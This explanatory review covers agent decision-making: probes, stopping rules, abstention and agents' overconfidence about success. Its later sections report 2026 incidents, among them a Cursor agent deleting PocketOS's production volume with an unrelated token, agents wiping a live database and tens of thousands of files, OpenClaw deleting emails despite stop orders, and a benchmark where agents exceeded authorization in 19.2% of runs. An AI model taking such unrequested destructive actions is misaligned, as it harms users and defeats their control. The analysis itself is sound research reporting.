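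Steering along the use direction corrected between 66% and 100% of the wrong decisions, so that direction does influence tool calls. The researchers did not steer along the need direction, arguing that no output shows what a model believes about its needs. But the tool call is an output that this belief should affect. If steering towards "need" never changed the tool call, that would be some evidence that the decision does not depend on this direction.

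### Unused information or a correlate?

All these results allow two interpretations. The model may have the right information but not use it to make the decision. Or the probe may have found something that only correlates with the fact, while the decision depends on a different, possibly less accurate representation.

Several findings support the routing-failure explanation. In the matrix games, Sobotka and colleagues could still decode the hidden facts in the last layers, so the information had not faded before the model chose its move. A linear classifier could not recover the equilibrium or the opponent's type from the raw moves and payoffs, so the probes for those facts were not just decoding the prompt. Natural Value Transport also improved decisions without giving the agent any new observations.

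The tool-use results are more open to the other interpretation. Longer multiplication problems are usually harder, so a probe for whether the model needs a tool may be detecting the problem's length rather than the model's view of its own ability. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) tested a related question, which tool a request calls for, and found that a separate text encoder given only the request did about as well as a readout of the model's hidden state. That result is a reason for caution about *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026), which infers from accurate probes in six models that the models know when they need a tool.

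One result from the matrix games also suggests that decisions can bypass the decoded belief. When the model had to work out the opponent's type from payoffs alone, the type was hardest to decode, yet Llama chose the best response 94% of the time. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that it may have worked directly from the moves and payoffs. (The 94% may be inflated, since an opponent who mixes moves according to an equilibrium can leave both replies equally good.)

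Weak steering along a probe's direction does not distinguish between the two, since Sadeghi and Becker's results show that it may be the wrong direction to push. Sobotka and colleagues argue that the distinction matters little for their conclusion, because if later layers can easily read an accurate estimate, a model that chooses badly has failed to use it. That is reasonable for a developer who wants to build a better agent around a probe. But their probes for the matrix games learned from about 2,600 games with the answers supplied, so the model may have had the information needed to form a belief without combining it, which would be a failure of integration rather than use.

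Jiang's method could help to separate these cases. A researcher would delete everything that lets a linear probe detect whether a problem needs a calculator, check that a newly trained probe does no better than chance, and then see whether the model still calls the calculator on the same problems as before. If its calls didn't change, the model was not using that information. If they became less accurate, it had been using the information, though not well enough.

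## Deciding when enough is known to act

An agent can nearly always make one more observation before it acts. It should do so as long as the expected value of that observation outweighs the drawbacks of making it. Decision theorists call the choice of when to stop an optimal stopping problem.

In the two-locker example, the robot has one try and earns 10 points for finding the key. Suppose it gives locker A a probability p of at least one half, and reading the label takes time worth 2 points. Opening A now is worth 10p points on average. Reading the label first is worth 10 − 2 = 8, so the robot should read it whenever p is below 0.8. If p is 0.6, reading the label gains 2 points on average.

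An overconfident robot with the same evidence might put p at 0.9. It expects 9 points from opening A immediately, so it skips the label and averages 6. It makes this mistake because its estimate of p is too high, even though its stopping rule is correct.

Looking only one observation ahead can also make an agent stop too soon. Suppose the robot has a scanner instead of the label, each scan uses 0.5 points, and each reading is independently right 80% of the time. Starting from even odds, the robot is 80% sure where the key is after one scan. A second scan alone would not improve its chance of finding the key, because a matching reading leaves its choice unchanged and a conflicting one returns it to even odds. But if the robot scans a third time whenever the first two readings disagree, it finds the key 89.6% of the time. This adds an average of 0.96 points, while the extra scans use an average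 of 0.66. The value of an observation therefore has to include the value of the later observations it makes worthwhile.

*Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026) studies the same problem in language-model agents. In its simplest version, one of several boxes holds a prize, and each look inside a box multiplies the eventual reward by γ, a number below one. The agent should guess as soon as its probability for some box exceeds γ. Even Qwen3-8B, a small model, could follow the best strategy when the researchers supplied the probabilities. Models are much worse at estimating the probabilities themselves. On a set of factual questions, the average gap between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy was 0.618. Fitting a correction to earlier answers reduced the gap to 0.029.

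### Crossing out answers

In robotics, the best-known stopping rule comes from Ren, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Explore until Confident*. Their robot explores a building to answer a multiple-choice question, such as whether the dishwasher is open. At each stop it takes a picture, and a vision-language model gives a probability f for each answer. The model often favoured one answer strongly while the robot was facing an empty wall. Ren and colleagues therefore also ask it whether the view is good enough to answer from, and use its probability of "yes" as a relevance score, r. Slightly rearranged, their formula measures the evidence against an answer as

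r × (1 − f)

The robot crosses out an answer for good once the evidence against it exceeds a threshold, and stops when only one answer is left. Suppose the threshold is 0.5. At the wall, the model gives "closed" a probability of 0.9, but r is only 0.05, so the evidence against "open" is about 0.05 and the robot keeps both answers. In front of the dishwasher, r is 0.9 and "open" has a probability of 0.8. The evidence against "closed" is now 0.72, so the robot crosses out "closed" and stops.

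Conformal prediction, a statistical method, sets the threshold. The researchers send the robot through 300 practice scenarios and record the strongest evidence that came up against the *correct* answer in each. So that the robot crosses out the correct answer at most 20% of the time, they use the 241st smallest of the 300 values as the threshold. If a new scenario comes from the same source as the practice ones, its value is equally likely to take any of the 301 ranks, so it has at most a 60/301 chance of exceeding the threshold, or just under 20%. This holds however bad the model's raw confidence is. A worse model produces a higher threshold, and the robot has to explore for longer.

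Ren and colleagues tested the conformal rule on 200 questions about scanned buildings, with a step limit that grew with floor area. To answer 58% of the questions correctly, the robot needed about 71% of the allowed steps with this rule and 85% with a simple threshold on relevance. In a 400-square-metre building, where the limit would be 60 steps, that would be roughly 43 steps instead of 51. A rule that stopped when the model's answer had low entropy did significantly worse, because the robot stopped at irrelevant views. In six trials with a physical robot, the conformal and relevance rules each gave four correct answers, and the conformal rule took fewer steps in two trials.

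Even when the robot used every step it was allowed, it answered only about 60% of questions correctly, largely because the model misread views that showed the answer. Most of the remaining errors had little to do with when it stopped.

### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee covers how often the correct answer stays on the list, averaged over all scenarios. It is weaker for the answers the robot gives when it stops early. If the robot narrows the list to one answer in only half of the scenarios, the 20% of scenarios where the list omits the correct answer could all fall in that half, and 40% of those answers would be wrong. When the robot runs out of steps or rules out every answer, it gives the model's answer from the most relevant view, and the guarantee doesn't cover that guess.

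The guarantee also fails if the new scenarios differ from the practice ones. A robot calibrated in flats has no guarantee in a hospital. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) lists changes that can undermine such guarantees even when the location stays the same, including worn hardware and drifting sensors. A new exploration strategy can also undermine them, since it changes which images the robot receives. *Calibrated for Which Policy?* (2026) handles this kind of change by reweighting the calibration data, but errors in the estimated weights reduce the coverage.

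Stopping early can break the guarantee if the designers are careless. Ren and colleagues avoid this by calibrating on whole trips, since an answer that is never ruled out during a whole trip is also never ruled out during any part of it. *Uncertainty-aware Feedback Loop Diagnosis* (2026), which applies conformal stopping to inspecting silicon wafers, adjusts its thresholds after calibration and states that it then has no exact guarantee.

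### Later robots

Most of the later systems have dropped conformal prediction and gone back to asking the model whether it knows enough to answer. *Memory-Centric Embodied Question Answering* (2025) describes MemoryEQA, which stops when the model's confidence passes a fixed threshold. *FAST-EQA* (Zhang, Savaliya and colleagues, 2026) shows GPT-4o the most relevant images and asks whether it can answer yet. *ConEQsA* (Wang, Liu and Zhi, 2025), which has a robot handle several questions at once, also relies on a model's estimate of its confidence. Conformal prediction was probably dropped in part because *Explore until Confident* needs the model's probability for each answer, which Ren and colleagues could not get from GPT-4V, the strongest model of the time.

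In *ASENA*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) compare results on the benchmark that Ren and colleagues introduced. ASENA lets a coding agent write and run programs that control a robot.

| System | Correct | Share of allowed steps |
|---|---|---|
| Explore until Confident | 58.4% | 52% |
| MemoryEQA with GPT-4o | 63.4% | 40% |
| FAST-EQA | 69.2% | 65% |
| ASENA, low effort | 74.8% | 13% |
| ASENA, high effort | 81.2% | 25% |

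These systems use different models, memories and ways of exploring, so the table can't show that asking the model is a better stopping rule. None of the newer rules has a guaranteed error rate. The two ASENA rows are easier to compare. High effort took about twice as many steps on this benchmark and gained 6.4 points, but on another, with questions about several objects, it took nearly three times as many steps and gained only 0.6 points.

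Some researchers have tried to make raw confidence safer to use. In *The Model Knows When to Stop* (2026), a model reading a long document stops once it is confident and its answer has stayed nearly the same over the last few steps. The second condition guards against brief spikes in confidence, but a stable answer may still be wrong. *Prune-Then-Plan* keeps calibration but applies it to choosing where to look next.

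### Searching after the source has failed

Language-model agents sometimes stop gathering information too early and sometimes too late. *DoGBench* (2026) cites a finding that search agents answered before they had enough evidence in 76.5% of runs, and some agents that search the web give up early. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, found agents that keep gathering information for far too long.

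In one experiment, seven agents used a search tool that could silently fail and return irrelevant paragraphs. After each search, a separate copy of the agent judged whether the result was useful. The agents whose judgements were recorded called a failing tool's results useless 97% to 100% of the time. Yet after five such judgements in a row, five of the seven agents stopped searching and gave an answer on at most 7% of questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so on one question out of 284. When the software forced it to answer at that point, it was right on 114.

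Giving the agents more information didn't fix this. When the prompt stated a limit of eight actions, the small models mostly answered on the eighth. When the researchers doubled the limit, those models waited until the sixteenth, with no gain in success. Success rates did rise when the software forced the agent to answer after the agent had judged five results in a row useless. Averaged over six patterns of failure and recovery, Claude Haiku 4.5's success rate rose from 50.1% to 59.8%, and Qwen3-8B's from 44.8% to 47.4%.

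The limit of five suits this test particularly well. Tools that had failed from the start either recovered after at most three bad results or never did, so the rule almost never cut off a tool that was about to work again. A real search index might recover after a sixth bad result. The test also scored a wrong answer no lower than no answer, which favours guessing. Claude Haiku 4.5 was wrong in 60% of its forced answers, and the small models in more than 80%. Where a wrong answer does harm, an agent should say that it doesn't know.

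### Questions a robot shouldn't answer

Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"*, collected 500 questions that people would ask a household robot and found that 32.4% lacked information needed for an answer. They then built AbstainEQA, which pairs 1,636 answerable questions from OpenEQA with 1,636 that a robot should decline. The second group comes in five kinds:

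- The answer requires handling something, such as opening a box to see what is inside.
- The question could refer to several things, such as "the white cabinet" in a room with two.
- The information isn't in what the robot saw, such as who put a vase on the table.
- The question assumes something false, such as a teddy bear on an empty bed.
- The answer is a matter of taste, such as whether a painting is beautiful.

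The table gives the share of these questions on which each model, or a person, abstained.

| Kind of question | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requires handling | 25.1% | 60.9% | 98.7% |
| Several possible referents | 3.7% | 4.4% | 88.6% |
| Missing information | 51.9% | 86.3% | 99.1% |
| False assumption | 13.2% | 39.7% | 94.2% |
| Matter of taste | 13.4% | 15.1% | 75.2% |
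| All | 22.2% | 42.8% | 91.2% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best of the six models, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 abstained only 1.0% of the time. Some of these failures are more worrying than others. A robot that calls a painting beautiful does no harm, and describing both cabinets is arguably better than refusing to answer, but inventing a material for a teddy bear that isn't there is clearly an error. Claude Opus 5.5's results in *Seeking in Space* showed that newer models haven't solved the problem.

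Prompting a model to abstain makes it abstain too much. Given a general instruction to abstain, Qwen2.5-VL-7B declined 75.9% of the unanswerable questions, up from 28.6%. But judging from the published precision figures, it also declined about 58% of the answerable ones, up from 9%. Given a more detailed instruction, the system from *Explore until Confident* declined nearly every question, answerable or not. Letting models reason first didn't help, and the largest Qwen3-VL model abstained less often with reasoning (21.7%) than without it (31.3%).

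Fine-tuning seemed to work much better. After training on examples, the same Qwen model correctly sorted 86.5% of questions into answerable and unanswerable. But when Wu and colleagues trained it with random images, it still scored 85.9%, and with no images it scored 86.5%. A simple classifier using only the words in each question scored 85.9%. The fine-tuned model had evidently learned from the wording, for example that questions with "who" tend to be unanswerable. It gave the same response to a question in different scenes, even when the right response differed. A better training set would include each question twice, once with images that answer it and once with images that don't.

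### Agents' forecasts of their own success

A coding agent faces a similar decision about its whole task. It can decline the task, give up partway or hand in its work, depending on how it estimates its chance of success.

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, offered models a series of programming contracts that paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure. They chose the tasks so that each model could do half of them. A model with perfect foresight would earn an average of 50 cents per contract, and one that accepted everything would earn nothing. All the models overestimated their chances, even after repeated failures. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to accept only about half the contracts and made a profit, while GPT-4.1 hardly changed and made almost none. Like the overconfident robot at the lockers, the models made roughly rational choices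 given their own estimates, but those estimates were too high.

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had a model attempt 100 difficult software tasks and asked a second copy of the model for estimates before, during and after the work. The second copy could read the code but not run it.

| Average estimate of success | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
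|---|---|---|---|
| Before starting | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Halfway through | 63% | 80% | 37% |
| Three-quarters through | 47% | 67% | 17% |
| After finishing | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |

The estimates fell during the work by about the same amount on tasks that later succeeded as on tasks that later failed, so the drop is not clear evidence of growing realism. AUROC measures how well estimates distinguish the two groups. It is the probability that a randomly chosen success has a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure, and guessing scores 0.5. The three models scored between 0.53 and 0.64 before starting work and between 0.51 and 0.58 afterwards. With only 100 tasks, this decline in AUROC could be due to chance.

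One task, adding a new dark-mode setting to a web browser, shows how seeing a solution might mislead a reviewer. Before any work, the model estimated a 45% chance of success and identified the main risk as finding the setting's exact name. After it read a plausible patch, its estimate was 82%, but the patch failed.

Barkan and colleagues found that the Claude Sonnet models instead grew more confident as they worked through software tasks. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because Barkan's team asked the working agent itself, while Kaddour and colleagues asked a copy observing it. Barkan's team also used different models and easier tasks.

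An agent can also do well on such measures just by recognising easy tasks. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) controls for this by comparing several attempts at the same household task in a text game. In that comparison, the agents' confidence had an AUROC of about 0.65, while the number of steps taken so far, which requires no judgement from the agent, scored 0.68 to 0.75.

### Asking, checking and reviewing

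A robot that lacks information can ask the person for it, but whether this helps depends on how well the robot recognises that something is missing. Suppose that Qwen2.5-VL-7B asked for clarification whenever it would otherwise abstain, and that its rates on AbstainEQA carried over to everyday questions, 32.4% of which need clarifying. For every 100 questions, the unprompted model would ask for clarification 9 times when it was needed and 6 times when it wasn't, and would fail to ask in 23 cases that needed it. With the general instruction to abstain, it would miss only 8 cases, but it would ask 39 unnecessary questions along with 25 necessary ones. Wu and colleagues note that robots in two earlier projects also asked too many questions.

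A quick check is most useful before a step that the agent can't undo. Ding and colleagues have an agent load a data file without knowing three details of its format. It can test one detail at a time or just run its code. Suppose each test reduces the eventual reward by 5% and each run reduces it by 30%. Testing all three details and then running the code leaves 0.95³ × 0.7, or 60%, of the reward. If the agent can guess each detail from the file's name with 67% accuracy, it gets all three right only 30% of the time. Running the code at once, and testing only after a failure, leaves about 50% on average, so the agent should test first. With 90% accuracy, running at once leaves 62%, which is slightly better than testing first. But if a failed run destroyed the file, running at once would leave only 51%, and the agent should test first.

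Ding and colleagues found that ordinary reinforcement learning didn't teach agents to adapt to such differences, but giving them the estimated probabilities did change their behaviour. The largest measured benefit of a check comes from *HumanCLAW*, where one model almost never reached its target without the check against the current image. The check takes one extra prompt each time.

For finished work, Kaddour and colleagues told the reviewer to look for bugs instead of asking whether the patch was correct. In one case, an ordinary reviewer gave a one-line patch an 85% chance of being correct. The bug-hunting reviewer noticed that another part of the program would still drop the new field and gave it 25%, and the patch did fail. Across the three models, the share of failed patches that got an estimate of 70% or more fell from 72% to 45%. Each review cost $0.52 instead of $0.23. Since about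 72 of every 100 patches failed, the extra cost was roughly $1.50 for each confident mistake avoided. The bug-hunting reviewers were still overconfident by 20 to 40 percentage points on average.

Some of the improvement comes only from lowering estimates overall. GPT-5.2-Codex lowered its estimates by nearly the same amount for failed patches (12 points) as for working ones (11), and rescaling the estimates from its ordinary reviews to fit past results gave much better calibration at no extra cost per review. Rescaling can't identify which patches are bad, though. Claude Opus 4.5 lowered its estimates by 16 points for failed patches and 8 for working ones, and Gemini 3 Pro by 18 and 5, which suggests that their bug-hunting found real faults. Neither difference was statistically significant.

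## Harm from acting on a misread situation

An agent that runs commands on a live system may do damage before anyone knows what it is about to do, whereas someone who tests an agent's patch before using it can catch a mistake. In 2026, several people described how agents had deleted their data, mostly while the agents were working on something else. In each case, one fact was decisive, such as which of two databases was live. We can therefore ask whether the agent ever received that fact, still had it when it acted, and took it into account.

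The answers are less certain than in an experiment, because most of the evidence comes from the people who lost the data. These cases also became known because they went badly, so they can't show how common such mistakes are.

### A guess about a storage volume

In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, PocketOS founder Jer Crane describes how his company, which makes booking software for car rental companies, lost its database on 24 April 2026. The coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing. It found that a credential didn't match and tried to fix this by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at the hosting company Railway. It looked for an API token, a key that lets software give commands, and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created that token to manage web domains. The volume turned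 out to hold the production database, which customers were using, and the deletion took nine seconds.

The deletion request, which is public, contains the volume's ID but not the environment the volume belongs to. The environment was the decisive fact, and neither Crane nor Railway reports the agent looking it up, so the agent probably never gathered it.

When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and that it hadn't checked whether the environments shared the volume. Crane calls this reply a confession, but the model wrote it after the event, with the outcome in its context window, in answer to a question that invited blame. Its statements about what it did are useful because anyone with the log can check them. Its statement about what it had believed is much weaker evidence, because a model that had never considered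 the difference between staging and production could have written the same thing.

Misunderstanding also explains only part of what happened. Even if the volume had belonged to staging, the agent would have deleted something nobody had asked it to delete, using a token Crane had created for a different purpose. In its reply, the agent quoted a rule against running destructive Git commands that the user hasn't requested. Git is a program that keeps the history of a project's files, so the rule as quoted didn't cover a deletion request to a hosting company, even though the request went against the rule's obvious purpose.

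### A live database in the wrong place

In July, a developer connected Claude Opus 5 to the live database of a personal website and let it run commands and fix problems with the database's structure on its own. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, retells the developer's Reddit post. The agent used Prisma, a database management tool, to compare two versions of the structure. Prisma can do this using a "shadow" database, which it empties and rebuilds from instructions stored with the project. The agent gave Prisma the live database's address as the shadow database. Prisma reset all 22 tables, including the users and their reviews. Two tables disappeared because the stored instructions were out of date and didn't include them.

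The agent entered the live address itself but failed to connect it with the fact that Prisma erases a shadow database. Antipov says the agent mistook the live database for a temporary one. But it could have given the same command if it knew the database was live and didn't know or recall what the option does. A clear label on the live database would help only with the first mistake. The agent recognised the damage within minutes, told the developer that the database was destroyed, and took the blame, but its message doesn't show which mistake it made.

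### Folders that led somewhere else

In September, a developer working on stock option data had Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, repair copies of some files and leave the originals alone. According to InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026), ten such tasks went well. In the eleventh, the agent had to rebuild a test area containing 614 Windows folders that were pointers to the live files. While clearing the area, it followed the pointers and deleted about 55,550 files. Only about 7,300 of these should have been deleted, and 48,218 were live. The deletion took 103 seconds, according to TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*.

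The folders were pointers, which was the decisive fact here, and it is unclear whether the agent ever saw this. *Un agent IA Claude Code aurait supprimé en seulement 103 secondes* traces the deletion to a cleanup script, written by the agent, that couldn't correctly recognise certain Windows links. If the script checked for links but missed this kind, the agent had understood the danger and made a programming error. If it had no such check, the agent probably hadn't considered the danger.

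Either way, nothing suggests that the agent chose to ignore its instruction to leave the originals alone. Of the four deletions, this is the clearest example of an agent causing harm without disregarding its limits. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup* describes a similar case, in which an agent mistook the user's home directory for a temporary backup.

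### An instruction to wait

Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, had used the agent OpenClaw on a small test inbox for weeks. In February she connected it to her real inbox and asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". The agent deleted more than 200 emails, as TechBriefly (2026) reports.

Willison (2026) reproduces Yue's explanation that her real inbox was large enough to trigger context compaction, and that the shortened history no longer contained her instruction. If so, the agent received the decisive instruction but didn't retain it. This would explain why it had behaved well on an inbox too small to need compaction, but CoClaw points out that the available evidence doesn't independently confirm her explanation. In a later post, quoted in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the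 keys to her emails*, Yue added that she had previously deleted every "be proactive" instruction she could find. She might have missed one, but she had not yet worked that out.

SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) reports that when Yue asked the agent whether it remembered her instruction, it said that it did and that it had violated the instruction. This reply seems to contradict Yue's explanation, but it is weak evidence because her question had just reminded the agent of the instruction. The text of the shortened history would be much better evidence.

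A lost instruction also can't explain everything in the screenshot that Willison describes. Between 6:00 and 6:03 p.m., Yue asked the agent what it was doing and then told it three times to stop. It kept running commands, including one with a comment about looping until everything old was gone. We can't tell from the screenshot whether the agent received her messages and disregarded them, or whether OpenClaw's software held them back until the current job finished.

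### Robotaxis in closed freeway lanes

An AI agent that drives a car can put people in physical danger if it misreads a situation. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Three cars had entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, according to Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026). Another had tried to get past a highway patrol car that was holding back traffic.

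Waymo already knew of the problem. It had recalled nearly 4,000 cars in June after more than a dozen such incidents, according to *Waymo recalls nearly 4,000 robotaxis after cars enter freeway work zones* (Miller, 2026). Some of those cars had driven past ramp-closure signs, CBS News reported in *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. In November, Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its cars because cars had entered closed freeway lanes 11 times. *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet* (Hale, 2026) reports that the company had no final fix. A second recall concerned cars that failed to stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand.

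These reports describe where the cars went but not what they detected. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* quotes the company as saying that a car may "inadvertently enter and continue driving in a closed freeway lane". The sensors may have missed the signs and cones. Or the software may have detected them without concluding that the lane was closed, or reached that conclusion and planned a route through the lane anyway. The word "continue" hints at more than one missed sign, because a car inside a closure will usually pass more cones, and perhaps workers. Waymo could probably tell which happened from the cars' recordings.

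The company says it has had no reports of collisions or injuries from the closed-lane problem. Its own published analyses report far fewer injury crashes than human drivers would be expected to have. But crash counts leave out cars that drive through a closure without hitting anything.

### Exceeding authority in one run out of five

News stories can't show how often such incidents happen, but researchers have turned some of them into tests. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) collects 44 documented cases in which an agent did something its user hadn't authorised, and develops them into 286 simulated tasks. Each task has an instruction, criteria for completing it, and a list of unauthorised actions. The agent can always finish the task without these actions, but nothing prevents it from taking them. In one run, the agent had permission to consult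 a forum about a programming error. It found the answer, but it also used the user's account to post a reply containing sensitive code.

Four models attempted each of 286 tasks at two levels of reasoning effort in three agent programs, for a total of 6,864 runs. The agent exceeded its authority in 19.2% of them. The rate ranged from 10.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol in its best configuration to 26.6% for GLM 5.3 in its worst. Zhang and colleagues built the tasks around known failures and put something in each that might mislead or tempt the agent. Everyday work presumably contains fewer such traps, so they go too far in inferring that a user who delegates five tasks can expect an agent to overstep in one.

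The 19.2% also counts both cases where an agent misunderstood its limits and cases where it disregarded them. Zhang and colleagues list 14 kinds of pressure on an agent. Some make its limits hard to work out, such as a vague instruction, outdated documentation, or so much material that the agent loses an early detail, as Yue believes happened in her case. Others leave the limits clear but inconvenient, as when the permitted route takes more steps than a forbidden shortcut. The main results don't separate these two groups, but they do show that agents overstepped more often under ordinary pressures (23.5%) than under malicious ones (17.6%), such as a forged approval.

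A smaller experiment repeated 30 of the tasks three times in every configuration. If each run had an independent 19% chance of a violation, agents would commit at least one violation in three runs 47% of the time (1 − 0.81³), but they did so only 24.3% of the time. Violations therefore tended to recur on the same tasks, which suggests that agents consistently either misread those tasks or preferred the shortcut.

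More reasoning hardly changed the overall rate, which was 19.3% at low effort and 19.1% at high effort. It lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's rate from 17.0% to 13.9% but raised Claude Sonnet 5's from 16.2% to 19.6%. More exploration could also do harm. Gemini 3.8 Flash, asked to find a target figure in its workspace, committed a violation by searching the home directory outside it and reading a private finance file, and it ran out of steps.

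Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for the rest. A cautious agent may both ask more and overstep less, so this doesn't show that asking prevents violations. In 214 of the 313 runs where the agent both asked the user something and exceeded its authority, it asked only after overstepping.

### Fewer permissions or better checks

Commentators disagree about what to blame for the deletions. Crane blames Cursor and especially Railway. Antipov blames the July deletion on both the agent's mistake and the developer's decision to give it unrestricted access. The Daily WTF blames PocketOS for letting the agent work without strict supervision, and argues that users switch off the approval steps that tools provide. Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, accepts that Railway's own design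 contributed, but also faults the agent's understanding. In his view, an agent works from an interpretation of its task that can drift, and it often misunderstands how production differs from staging.

Each remedy would have done something different in each case.

| Case | Narrower permissions | Undo or backup | A check by the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | Prevents the deletion if the token can't delete volumes | Reverses it | Look up the volume's environment |
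| July database | Prevents it if the agent can only read live data | Reverses it if the backup is complete | Look up what a shadow database is for |
| September files | Prevents it if the agent can only read the live files | Reverses it if the backup is stored elsewhere | Count the files before deleting them |
| Inbox | Prevents it if the agent can only read emails | Restores the emails | Confirm with Yue before deleting |
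| Waymo | Prevents it by keeping cars off freeways | No help in a collision | Recognise that the lane is closed |

Restricting permissions looks like the more reliable way to prevent the deletions because it works whatever the agent believes. Yue's case is the simplest, since an agent that only has to make suggestions doesn't need permission to delete. In the July case, the developer wanted the agent to repair the database's structure, so the agent would have needed a separate copy to work on.

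Permissions also have to match the specific danger. Crane says that Railway offered no way to limit its tokens. Abdelwahab says that tokens limited to one project or environment already existed, but that Railway's process made it too easy to create one with access to everything. Those limits restrict where a token works but not what it can do there. A token for managing the live service's domains would presumably need access to production, so it could still have deleted the volume. A limit on the type of operation, which Crane also asks for, would have stopped the agent.

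Requiring a person's approval works only if they understand the request. The July command might have looked harmless because it was meant to compare two structures. In September, the developer wanted the agent to clear the test area and would probably have approved the request. A preview that counted the files would have shown about 55,550 instead of roughly 7,300, and either the developer or the agent could have noticed the problem.

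Backups limit the damage but don't correct the mistake. PocketOS first had to restore a copy that was three months old, although Railway later recovered all the data. Railway already gave dashboard users 48 hours to undo a volume deletion, and it has since extended this to deletions made through the API. The September developer had a Git repository, but the agent deleted its stored file contents too, so Git could still list thousands of file names but couldn't restore the files.

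The agent's own checks take little time by comparison. If it takes a minute to look up a volume's environment and two days to recover from deleting the wrong one, the lookup saves time on average whenever the chance of a mistake exceeds about 1 in 2,900. However, the agent has to realise there is something to check. An agent that has lost an instruction to wait has no reason to look for it, so the software would have to preserve such instructions through compaction or enforce them itself.

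Waymo can't rely on permissions in the same way, because a car allowed on a freeway must be free to choose its lane, and nobody can approve every lane change. California's ban keeps the cars out of freeway closures by stopping freeway service altogether, and Waymo has extended the pause to its other markets. Waymo must show the department that it has corrected the problem before the ban can be lifted.
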